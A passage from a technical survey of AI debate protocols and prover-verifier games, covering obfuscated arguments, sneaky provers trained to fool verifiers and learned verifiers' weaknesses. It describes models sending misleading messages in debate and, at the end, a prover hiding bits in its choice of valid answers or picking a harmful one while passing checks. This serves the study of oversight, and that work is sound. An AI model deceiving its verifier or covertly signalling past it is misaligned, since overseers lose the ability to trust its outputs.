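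Experiments with language models have led some researchers to give up the zero-sum rule. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026) found that models assigned to opposing sides sent misleading messages to win, while models told to seek consensus suppressed useful disagreements. The paper analyses competitive debate as "cheap talk", a game in which sending a message does not itself affect the players' payoffs, and proposes a collaborative debate instead. In the theorems, by contrast, every debate ends with something the verifier can check, so a misleading message loses to a good reply. Collaboration may help when models make honest mistakes, but it weakens Bob's incentive to expose a lie that benefits them both.

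## Debaters with limited computing power

In the halving debate about a computation of 2^100 steps, Bob has to know which half of Alice's claim is false. No general method finds the false half much faster than running the computation. The proof that debate decides every problem in PSPACE assumes that Bob can find it, but a real model has to answer with limited computing power and may have to guess. The results on how few bits a verifier needs to read depend on the same assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a logarithmic number of queries is still enough when the debaters face computational limits.

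Limited computing power also affects the two sides unequally, because a long argument that contains a mistake can be easy to write even when the mistake is very hard to find.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people. In such an argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The argument has very few flawed steps and is too long for random checks to find one.

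Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong by running a standard test, which doesn't find the factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor below some *X* and none above it. Bob must choose which half to dispute, and she then splits that half in the same way. Only numbers up to the square root matter, and there are about 2^1024 of them, so about 1,024 rounds lead to a single candidate. If Bob could choose correctly every time, he would have factored the number, which no known algorithm does in polynomial time. If he tosses a coin in each round, his probability of success is about 2^-1024.

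Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that a primality test is much easier to verify than a search for factors. They were more worried about ordinary-looking arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

They also gave a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a claim *X*, Alice picks a statement *B* that seems as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

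1. *B* implies *X*.
2. If *B* implies *X*, then *X* is true.

Together these two claims prove *X*. If *X* is true, both claims are true. If *X* is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. Since Bob doesn't know whether *B* is true, he doesn't know which claim to attack. Alice can split each claim again with a new statement. After 20 levels she has 1,048,576 claims, and if *X* is false, exactly one of them is false.

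If the judge refused to accept any long argument that a single error would destroy, it would also reject many honest arguments. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote for their physics problems had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument probably contains an error somewhere, just as an honest Bob does about an obfuscated argument. Random checks almost always pass in both cases.

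Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if it had one. A random search would find it if the argument is short, or if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong. They wrote that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which a prover sends one written proof and a polynomial-time verifier checks it using random coin flips. MA lies inside PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be much smaller.

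### Writing out every step

One solution is to stop Alice from choosing how to break up the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, assume that both debaters have the same fixed program, which may include questions for a person. Alice runs it and writes down every step, including her predictions of the person's answers. Bob runs it too, compares the two records and points to the first difference. The verifier checks only that step, which requires at most one answer from the person.

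If the program takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation does not help Alice, because Bob can run the whole program himself. The program may also check a solution that Alice proposes, such as a plan with a step-by-step justification. Finding the plan may be hard, but both debaters can check it efficiently once she has written it down.

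This version assumes that a question always gets the same answer. The paper's main theorem allows random answers, so a question about whether a study is flawed might get a yes 75% of the time. Alice then has to state probabilities, and she could make each one slightly wrong. Over *T* steps, errors of about 1/*T* can add up to a large change in the result, even though each error is too small for the verifier to notice.

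The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the program to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the program outputs yes must change by less than *K*δ. If a program asks 1,000 questions, each answered yes with probability 80%, and outputs the majority answer, *K* = 3 is enough. Suppose it instead outputs yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, and each answer is certain to be yes. Lowering every probability by a tiny δ then lowers the probability that the program outputs yes by almost 1,000δ, so *K* has to be about 1,000.

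The protocol builds up the record of the computation one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is uniformly random if either debater is honest.
3. The next bit is 1 if this result is at most Alice's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
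4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks the stated probability is wrong. The verifier then puts the disputed question to people many times and rejects Alice's claim if the share of yes answers is too far from her figure.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the program's final output.

The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repetition raises this. The verifier asks on the order of *K*² questions, whatever the program's running time *T*, so the protocol saves questions if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. The constant factor is large, and even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers in the published protocol, because the verifier has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability.

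Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, people judge that one study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them call it flawed.

The main limitation is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from 2024, explains why this may take too much computation. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that replace very long chains of human reasoning. Suppose it solves a problem in a million steps, each of which expands into a million steps that a person could check. The debaters would have to write out 10^12 steps for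 the full argument, but only about two million in total if they expanded just the one disputed step.

However, expanding only one step makes obfuscation possible again. Alice can now include steps that neither debater knows how to evaluate, such as "there is no factor in this interval". The post discusses letting Bob test whether she can answer such questions. He could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. This works for factoring because it is easy to create a problem along with its solution. For some puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, creating even one such pair is hard, so the method does not work in general.

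### Estimating where a mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that Bob find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into *q* subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true, and Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw made with that probability.
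2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. A trusted random source draws one combination, which makes the current claim either true (1) or false (0).
4. If Alice said "too low", her reward is this 1 or 0 minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
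5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, while still holding that the whole claim is false. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob is like a code reviewer who suspects a bug in a tangled function but can't say which line contains it.

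But a dishonest Bob can say exactly the same about a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still claim that one is false, which puts each of his probabilities off by only 0.1 but makes his verdict on the whole claim completely wrong. To prevent this, the theorem requires honest arguments to be *stable*. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the combined verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. When ten true subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10, because one error in a random place makes each answer wrong only 10% of the time but the verdict wrong every time. If ρ is low, Bob cannot be badly wrong about a claim without being noticeably wrong about some subclaim.

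An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she makes. If she can, and her argument is stable, her expected reward over *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Soundness requires neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. If Alice's only argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol does not reward her for it.

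Bob may need far more computing power than Alice, though only by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. The theorem guarantees a circuit for Bob whose size is on the order of *q*2^(3q)*nd*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims and each gate may query Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims, so *q* must be small. The error η must also be smaller than the reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that reward can be as low as 1/4,096, which makes 1/η² at least about 17 million.

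The soundness guarantee is also weaker than that of doubly efficient debate in two respects. It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. It also assumes that Alice commits to her strategy first and Bob then finds a good reply, as in a Stackelberg game. If both play close to optimally in this order, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. But the proof only shows that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, and nobody can do that for a hard problem because the true answers are unknown.

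The theorem's first version defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol to other safety researchers. In the discussion that followed, Barnes replied that it doesn't solve her original examples, since it excludes honest arguments in which every step has to be right, and Irving agreed that Bob needs to know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to choose arguments that Bob can't defend against.

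Training may also fail to find the strategies that the theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The copies settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies instead of honest ones. This failure may be due to the set-up, because the models were very small and the estimator learned from answers that larger models supplied, not from the protocol's own rewards. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory of how people can oversee stronger AI systems.

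### Checking how much one error matters

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Without giving any probabilities, Bob either shows that Alice's argument depends too much on a few subclaims or picks one subclaim to examine.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a certain method, and lists 66 that do. If there is no such majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the method. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he finds a false subclaim with probability at least 17/66, just over 1/4. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false subclaim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1/50.

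*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this reasoning to any rule for combining subclaims. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. Bob gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight he can use.

In the example with 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With more papers and the same two-thirds share, the total approaches 4. For a claim that 50 of 99 papers support the method, the total is 50. If all *q* subclaims must be true, the total is *q*. This quantity equals the smallest ρ for which a step is ρ-stable.

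The debate has an agreed limit ρ and runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers yes or no to each. She loses if the agreed rule, such as majority vote, does not turn these answers into her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to his weights, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
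4. After *d* levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

If Alice's answer to a claim is false, some of her answers to the subclaims are also false. Correcting all of these would change the verdict, so together they form a sensitive block. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each of the d levels, so he reaches a false answer at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

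With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so 293 debates catch it with probability above 99%. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom, but an honest Alice has to answer only 297 subclaims in each debate. The number of repetitions is on the order of 4^d instead of *q*^d.

This protocol works for each individual question, unlike prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither has to adapt to the other. An honest Alice with a true claim and a suitable argument wins every debate. An honest Bob follows the same sampling rule against every dishonest Alice and, with enough repetitions, almost certainly catches her. Training should be easier because Bob does not have to learn a new reply each time Alice changes her strategy.

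The table compares the protocols for arguments with *d* levels and *q* subclaims per claim.

| Protocol | Bob's task | What an honest argument needs | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly efficient debate | Point to a false step | Debaters can write out every step; low *K* if answers are random | Debaters' work of order *q*^d; a constant number of human answers, or order *K*² if they are random | Every question; honest side wins against any opponent |
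| Prover-estimator debate | Estimate how likely subclaims are to be true | Low ρ; Alice can answer every subclaim | Bob's circuit grows with 2^(3q) and 1/η² | Average over questions; Bob adapts to Alice |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | Check the sensitivity and sample a subclaim | Low ρ; Alice can answer every subclaim | Order ρ^d debates for a fixed chance of catching a lie, one human answer each | Every question; honesty is a dominant strategy |

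The ε-robust computations that need only one prover also have low sensitivity, at most about 1/ε. The single-prover protocols require a program fixed in advance, whereas Alice can choose how to split her claims as the debate proceeds.

A contract in which all 1,000 passages must be right has a sensitivity of 1,000, so the new protocol saves nothing when Alice claims the contract is good. If she claims it is bad, the sensitivity is 1 because she can name one bad passage. Claims with a narrow margin are also hard to defend. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a method, an honest Alice loses under a limit of 4 unless she finds a different argument.

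### Why a better protocol would need more than answers

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. Their lower bound assumes that Bob is honest and works with the judge, and that together they see the entire tree of subclaims. They can talk to Alice freely but can make only *m* queries to the human judgement oracle. Each claim at the bottom of the tree corresponds to a different question for the oracle, and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ.

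The proof resembles the one about whether a person objects to an even number of passages:

1. Start with answers that make the original claim true, and work out how likely Bob and the judge are to query each question at the bottom.
2. Choose a sensitive block at the top of the tree that they are unlikely to look into. Within each subclaim in that block, choose another such block, and continue down to the bottom. The chance that they query any of the chosen questions is at most *m*/ρ^d.
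3. Reverse the answers to the chosen questions. The original claim is now false, but Bob and the judge notice a difference only if they query one of those questions.

To be right with probability 99% in both cases, they need at least 0.98ρ^d queries. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 queries, while the protocol needs 293 for the same confidence. The protocol is therefore optimal up to a constant factor for any fixed level of confidence. This holds for each argument separately, so a better protocol can't exploit differences in difficulty between arguments with the same sensitivity.

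The bound also counts Bob's queries, which in this model stand for his own predictions of what a person would say, so it does not imply that people must answer ρ^d questions. Doubly efficient debate needs only one human answer when answers are fixed, but the debaters may have to go through all *q*^d questions. In the new protocol, Bob could likewise check the sampled claims himself and send the judge only one that he believes is false. The amount of computation would still be at least on the order of ρ^d.

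To get below ρ^d, a protocol must use information other than answers to individual questions. The proof that one prover can convince a verifier of any claim in PSPACE does this by turning a formula into a polynomial. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code that produces a person's answers. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about judgement would help. For claims that a computer can check, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for proofs in Lean and leaving only the less precise claims to debate.

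Another approach uses Bob's knowledge of the subject. The lower bound assumes that he has only the structure of the argument and the answers to his queries, with no other way to tell which branch is likely to contain the mistake. But a mathematician can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false, even if a full refutation would be long. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can distinguish arguments in which the debaters would recognise the faulty branch from those in which they would not. Such a protocol could accept long arguments that depend on every step, as long as the debaters understood them well enough to find an error. Nobody has yet found a way for Bob to prove to the judge that he would have noticed an error.

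## Provers and verifiers trained by playing a game

In every protocol so far, someone wrote the verifier's rules and proved that they work. For many tasks, nobody knows what those rules should be. The verifier can instead be a neural network that learns from examples which messages to trust, while another network learns to convince it.

The proof that Freivalds' check is sound takes a few lines of algebra and covers every possible prover. A trained verifier has no such proof. Researchers can measure how often the provers they have trained get false claims past it, but another prover may succeed more often.

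### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of training into a game. Both players receive a yes-or-no question. The prover sends the verifier one message about it, and the verifier then gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to yes, whether or not yes is correct. The two penalties are therefore the same when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, lowering one raises the other.

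At an equilibrium of this game, neither player gains by switching strategy. Anil and colleagues asked when these equilibria are valid proof systems. The answer depends on which player has to commit to a strategy first, as a small example shows.

Suppose half the maps the players will meet have a three-colouring. The prover can send a valid colouring whenever one exists and a blank page otherwise, or it can always send a blank page. The verifier can check the message, giving yes a probability of 99% after a valid colouring and 1% after anything else. Or it can ignore the message and always say 50%. With logarithms to base 2, the average penalties are:

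| | Prover sends colourings | Prover sends only blank pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier checks** | Verifier 0.01, prover 3.33 | Verifier 3.33, prover 6.64 |
| **Verifier ignores messages** | Verifier 1, prover 1 | Verifier 1, prover 1 |

If the verifier commits to a strategy first, it can work out how the prover will reply. If it commits to checking, the prover does better by sending colourings, which reduces the prover's loss from 6.64 to 3.33 and leaves the verifier with a loss of only 0.01. Ignoring messages would give the verifier a loss of 1, so it commits to checking, and the result is a valid proof system.

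If the prover commits first and the verifier adapts, the result is the opposite. A prover that commits to sending colourings has a loss of 3.33, because the verifier will check them. If it commits to blank pages instead, the verifier has nothing to check and its best reply is to output 50% every time, which gives the prover a loss of only 1. The prover therefore chooses blank pages, and the verifier learns nothing from it. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

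If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, it is an equilibrium for the prover to send a colouring and the verifier to check it. It is also an equilibrium, though a bad one, for the prover to send a blank page and the verifier to ignore it. Neither player can improve on the bad equilibrium by changing strategy alone, because a colouring doesn't help if the verifier ignores it, and checking doesn't help if the page is blank.

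When the players see the question also matters. A verifier that knows the map before it chooses a strategy can always say yes or always say no, whichever is right for that map, and never learn to check anything. Combining the order of moves with when the question appears gives eight games. Anil and colleagues proved that equilibria and valid proof systems coincide in only two of them, those in which the verifier commits first and the question comes later. The proof assumes that the verifier has at least one available strategy that is complete and has no soundness error.

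Training does not follow any of these orders exactly, because both networks change in small steps. For a simplified version of the game, Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the valid proof system when both players learn together. When the prover leads, it ends up sending only uninformative messages.

### Tests on small puzzles

In one experiment, the networks played the game on 10 by 10 images of red and blue squares. Each image contained a plus sign, and the prover's task was to convince the verifier that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so it needed a position to check. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus if it was blue. If the plus was red, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected the claim.

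High accuracy during training does not show that a verifier is sound. It may have learned to recognise some habit of its prover that happens to go with true claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the frozen verifier would accept. The verifier trained in the game still accepted every true claim and scored 1.0 for rejecting false ones against the retrained prover, and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped it scored 0.0 in both tests. It had never met a false claim that someone wanted it to believe. (The tables label these scores "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision. The captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

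### Helpful and sneaky solutions to school mathematics

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) scaled the game up to language models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models now far outperform. The questions were school mathematics problems with known answers. The main verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The prover wrote a full solution with a final answer, and the verifier scored how likely the answer was to be right.

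Each round of training had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

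Both models were then reset to their original weights, and the new solutions were added to the verifier's training data. A trick that worked in one round was therefore much less likely to work in the next.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reproduces a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third, all its arithmetic was right, but it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so it gave her father's age as 75.

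Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid readers 45 seconds to judge each solution, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. They also trained a prover only to give correct answers. Its answers were usually right, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI reports that readers made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, readers judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model had.

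Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Readers became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with only ten readers, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or practice could have affected the trend. The results for helpful solutions come from the larger study, which showed the solutions in random order.

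The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained fresh sneaky provers against frozen verifiers and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

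A verifier could also learn to recognise the two roles by their writing style instead of checking the mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than guessing, so style was no longer a useful clue. With a different reward, which never gave the prover credit for an answer that went against its role, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

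### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might come from asking one model to solve a problem and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026 with much smaller open models. They first trained a solver only for correct answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for the verifier without changing the final answer.

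On 1,024 test problems, the original model got 9.6% right and the trained solver 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3%, while the translator got 56.9%, almost the same as the solver. The loss of accuracy therefore appeared again with different models and was larger than before, and separating the two jobs nearly removed it. However, Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover may also have scored poorly because it could not reason privately before writing its proof.

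They did not test the translated solutions on people. They describe the solutions as shorter and more structured, which may or may not help a reader spot a mistake. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of all answers here, so the verifier still has to find them.

### Average errors and worst cases

The theorem of Anil and colleagues requires a verifier with no soundness error, which limits its proofs to problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the theorem fails once some error is allowed. An equilibrium then need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa. They call a system valid if its highest probabilities of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one add up to less than 1.

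In one example, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept every true claim, and to accept false claims with probability 3/8. For one of the false claims, the prover could raise that probability to 5/8 by sending a different message. The system is valid either way, but the game rewards the prover for fooling the verifier, so the honest prover gains by switching to that message.

The other half of the result arises because the game penalises average errors, while soundness concerns the worst case. Suppose half of all claims are true and the verifier can mix two rules. The first is a weak but valid test that accepts every true claim and five-eighths of the false ones. The second ignores the prover, and is right about the 98% of claims that are familiar and wrong about the rest. The verifier minimises its average penalty by putting about 94% of the weight on the second rule. It then accepts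 about 98% of false unfamiliar claims and 6% of true ones.

Hammond and Adam-Day restored the link between equilibria and valid proof systems by changing the penalties. Their verifier minimises the sum of its worst error on any true claim and its worst error on any false claim. If the verifier also commits first, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. Their game also allows many messages in both directions, so in principle it can handle any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with two provers that can't communicate with each other. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power and allow any polynomial-time verifier, so a particular pair of networks may learn to do far less.

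Training can measure the worst case only over the examples it has, not over all inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day show that adding a player to search for the hardest inputs could replace the worst-case penalty, but their experiments used simpler training methods.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. They had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained an inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The verifier's accuracy was around 11% higher when it conversed with one or two provers than when it was trained alone. Part of this gap came from the training method, which used only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. This reinforced the verifier's early tendency to answer no. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the right answers, the verifier trained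 alone became much more accurate.

### Training only the prover

A verifier doesn't need to be trained if someone can write down a sound one. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) keeps the verifier fixed and trains only the prover, a model that gives an answer and then answers the verifier's questions about it. Soundness holds for every input and every prover. Only completeness depends on training, because the model may fail to prove some of its correct answers.

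Finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is a simple example. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and sends the numbers 1 and −1 as a proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger, and no prover can pass this check with a wrong answer.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. One way to train such a model is transcript learning, in which it imitates conversations that ended in acceptance. The other is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, in which it interacts with the verifier itself and learns from the conversations in which it succeeds. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. *Models That Prove Their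 Own Correctness* reports that a model trained on annotated transcripts convinced the verifier 96% of the time. The experiment tested the training method but did not extend what the verifier could solve efficiently, since Euclid's algorithm already computes greatest common divisors quickly.

If a model convinces the verifier with probability β and the soundness error is *s*, its answers are correct with probability at least β − *s*. For somebody with one particular question, the verifier's verdict on the answer is more useful than this average. An ordinary model with 96% accuracy does not indicate which 4% of its answers are wrong. With a self-proving model, the user runs the verifier on the answer and discards it if the proof fails.

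Amit and colleagues trace a now widespread technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to their second training method. The technique rewards a language model when a program confirms its output, often by comparing it with a stored answer. This works in training, but a user with a new question has no stored answer. A self-proving model can still convince the user because its verifier does not need to know the answer in advance.

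The method requires a verifier that someone has written and proved sound. Guan and colleagues point out that self-proving models cover only computations that already have interactive proofs, which leaves out programs that consult a person's judgement. This is why learned verifiers appeal to researchers, even though no one has proved them sound.

### When a stronger prover arrives

Kirchner and colleagues proved that in a verifier-first equilibrium of their game, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution. The proof allows the prover to use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, so in theory the result holds however strong the prover is.

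The theorem also assumes that the verifier can reach a penalty of zero. Kim and Lee state this assumption in their version of the proof, where a verifier that reaches zero perfectly classifies answers as right or wrong. A verifier this good could solve a school problem by itself, by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until it accepted an answer. The theorem therefore does not show that a weak verifier can become reliable. It also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues say they have no such guarantee for neural networks. When attacks stop succeeding, the verifier may be sound, or the attackers may not have had enough time to find an attack that works.

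Suppose a trained verifier always gives the same solution the same score, and wrongly accepts one in a million of the incorrect solutions a prover might write. A prover that tries 1,000 of them in training has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that passes, so the verifier will probably look perfect. A later prover that can try ten million on a copy of the verifier will almost certainly find one, and can then reuse it every time.

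One round of Freivalds' check has a far higher error rate, but a prover can't search in advance for a wrong matrix that is sure to pass, because the verifier picks its random list after receiving the matrix. Repeating the check with fresh lists also reduces the error, whereas rerunning a fixed network on the same solution gives the same verdict.

A learned verifier can still be provably sound in some settings. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a finite list of candidate verifiers that is known to include a perfect one. The learner keeps every candidate that fits the training examples and accepts a solution only if all of them accept it. The perfect candidate always fits, so the learner never accepts a faulty solution, whoever wrote it. However, it may need many examples before it also accepts most correct solutions. The paper's bound on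 that number grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and a network with only 1,000 on-off settings can represent up to 2^1,000 candidates.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves guarantees for a learned verifier that checks reasoning step by step, even when the models change their behaviour after seeing its past verdicts. It also bounds how many problems and correct judgements the verifier needs to learn from. If at least one of the models has a reasonable chance of proposing a correct next step, the verifier can combine their weak attempts into a much more reliable system.

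Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that approval from a verifier that is just a trained language model counts as evidence only if someone has bounded the verifier's chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use. A good average score is not enough, because language models acting as judges are known to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and a prover could exploit these biases. In two of the paper's stress tests, a verifier model rejected most of the deliberately wrong arguments it saw, but this is weak evidence of how it would do against a prover that is better at arguing.

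The bound can come from the task instead. If a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and violates at least one, an organiser who checks one requirement at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/200. This holds however persuasive the prover is, provided the organiser looks up the speakers and rooms in records that the prover cannot change.

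## What a prover can still choose when every accepted claim is true

Suppose the organiser confirms that the schedule meets all 200 requirements. Thousands of other schedules may meet them too, and the prover chose which one to send. It could give its owner's talk the best slot, put a rival's last on Friday afternoon, and still pass every check.

This freedom is easy to overlook, because the following argument sounds convincing:

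1. A sound verifier accepts only true claims.
2. The verifier acts only on the verdict.
3. The prover therefore cannot steer the verifier.

The first premise holds for every protocol with a proof of soundness, apart from its small soundness error and any mistakes the verifier makes. The second fails as soon as someone uses the message itself. The organiser needs an actual schedule to run the conference, and a company that checks a program against its tests then runs that program.

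### How much a free choice can carry

A prover who can choose among *N* messages that would all pass can send up to log₂ *N* bits to anyone who knows the code. If a query has 1,024 acceptable answers, the prover and an accomplice can number them from 0 to 1,023, so each answer carries 10 bits. A hundred such queries carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text. A map of 20 regions in a row, where each region touches only the next, has 3 × 2^19 valid colourings with three colours. A colouring takes 40 bits to write at two bits per region, and the prover's choice of colouring can carry just over 20 bits.

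A prover can also exploit its choice without an accomplice, by picking the acceptable answer that best serves its own goal. Suppose one acceptable answer in 1,000 has some harmful property. A prover that can choose among 1,024 acceptable answers drawn independently at random finds a harmful one with probability 64%, and with 10,000 it almost always does.

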